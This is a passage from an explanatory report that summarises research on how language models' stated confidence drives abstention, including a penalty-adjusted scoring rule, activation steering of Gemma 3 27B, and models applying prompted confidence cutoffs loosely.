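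When Wang and colleagues used software to apply the rule to the stated ratings, every model scored better. GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But the rule doesn't correct overconfident ratings, and even with it, none of the ten models reached 0 on this exam, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reaches a more favourable conclusion. The researchers gave GPT-4o and three open models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. In all four models, the confidence stated in the first round helped predict which questions the model would later decline, even after accounting for its token probabilities. When the researchers altered the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, its abstention rate fell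 to 7% with a push towards high confidence and rose to 66.5% with a push towards low confidence.

The models in this study also abstained more when the prompt set a higher cutoff, but they applied it loosely. When GPT-4o's calibrated token confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a stated cutoff of only about 46%. Gemma mostly ignored the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. Theron similarly found that Qwen reconsidered about as often at a rating of exactly 50% as at 10%, although the instruction to reconsider applied only below 50%.

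In one study, the model was told the penalty and had to work out the cutoff, while in the other, the model was either urged to be cautious or told the cutoff directly. Together, the studies suggest that confidence influences a model's decisions, but that a developer can't rely on the model to apply a particular cutoff. The system should therefore compare the rating with the cutoff in software and send the model a separate request to re-examine any flagged step.
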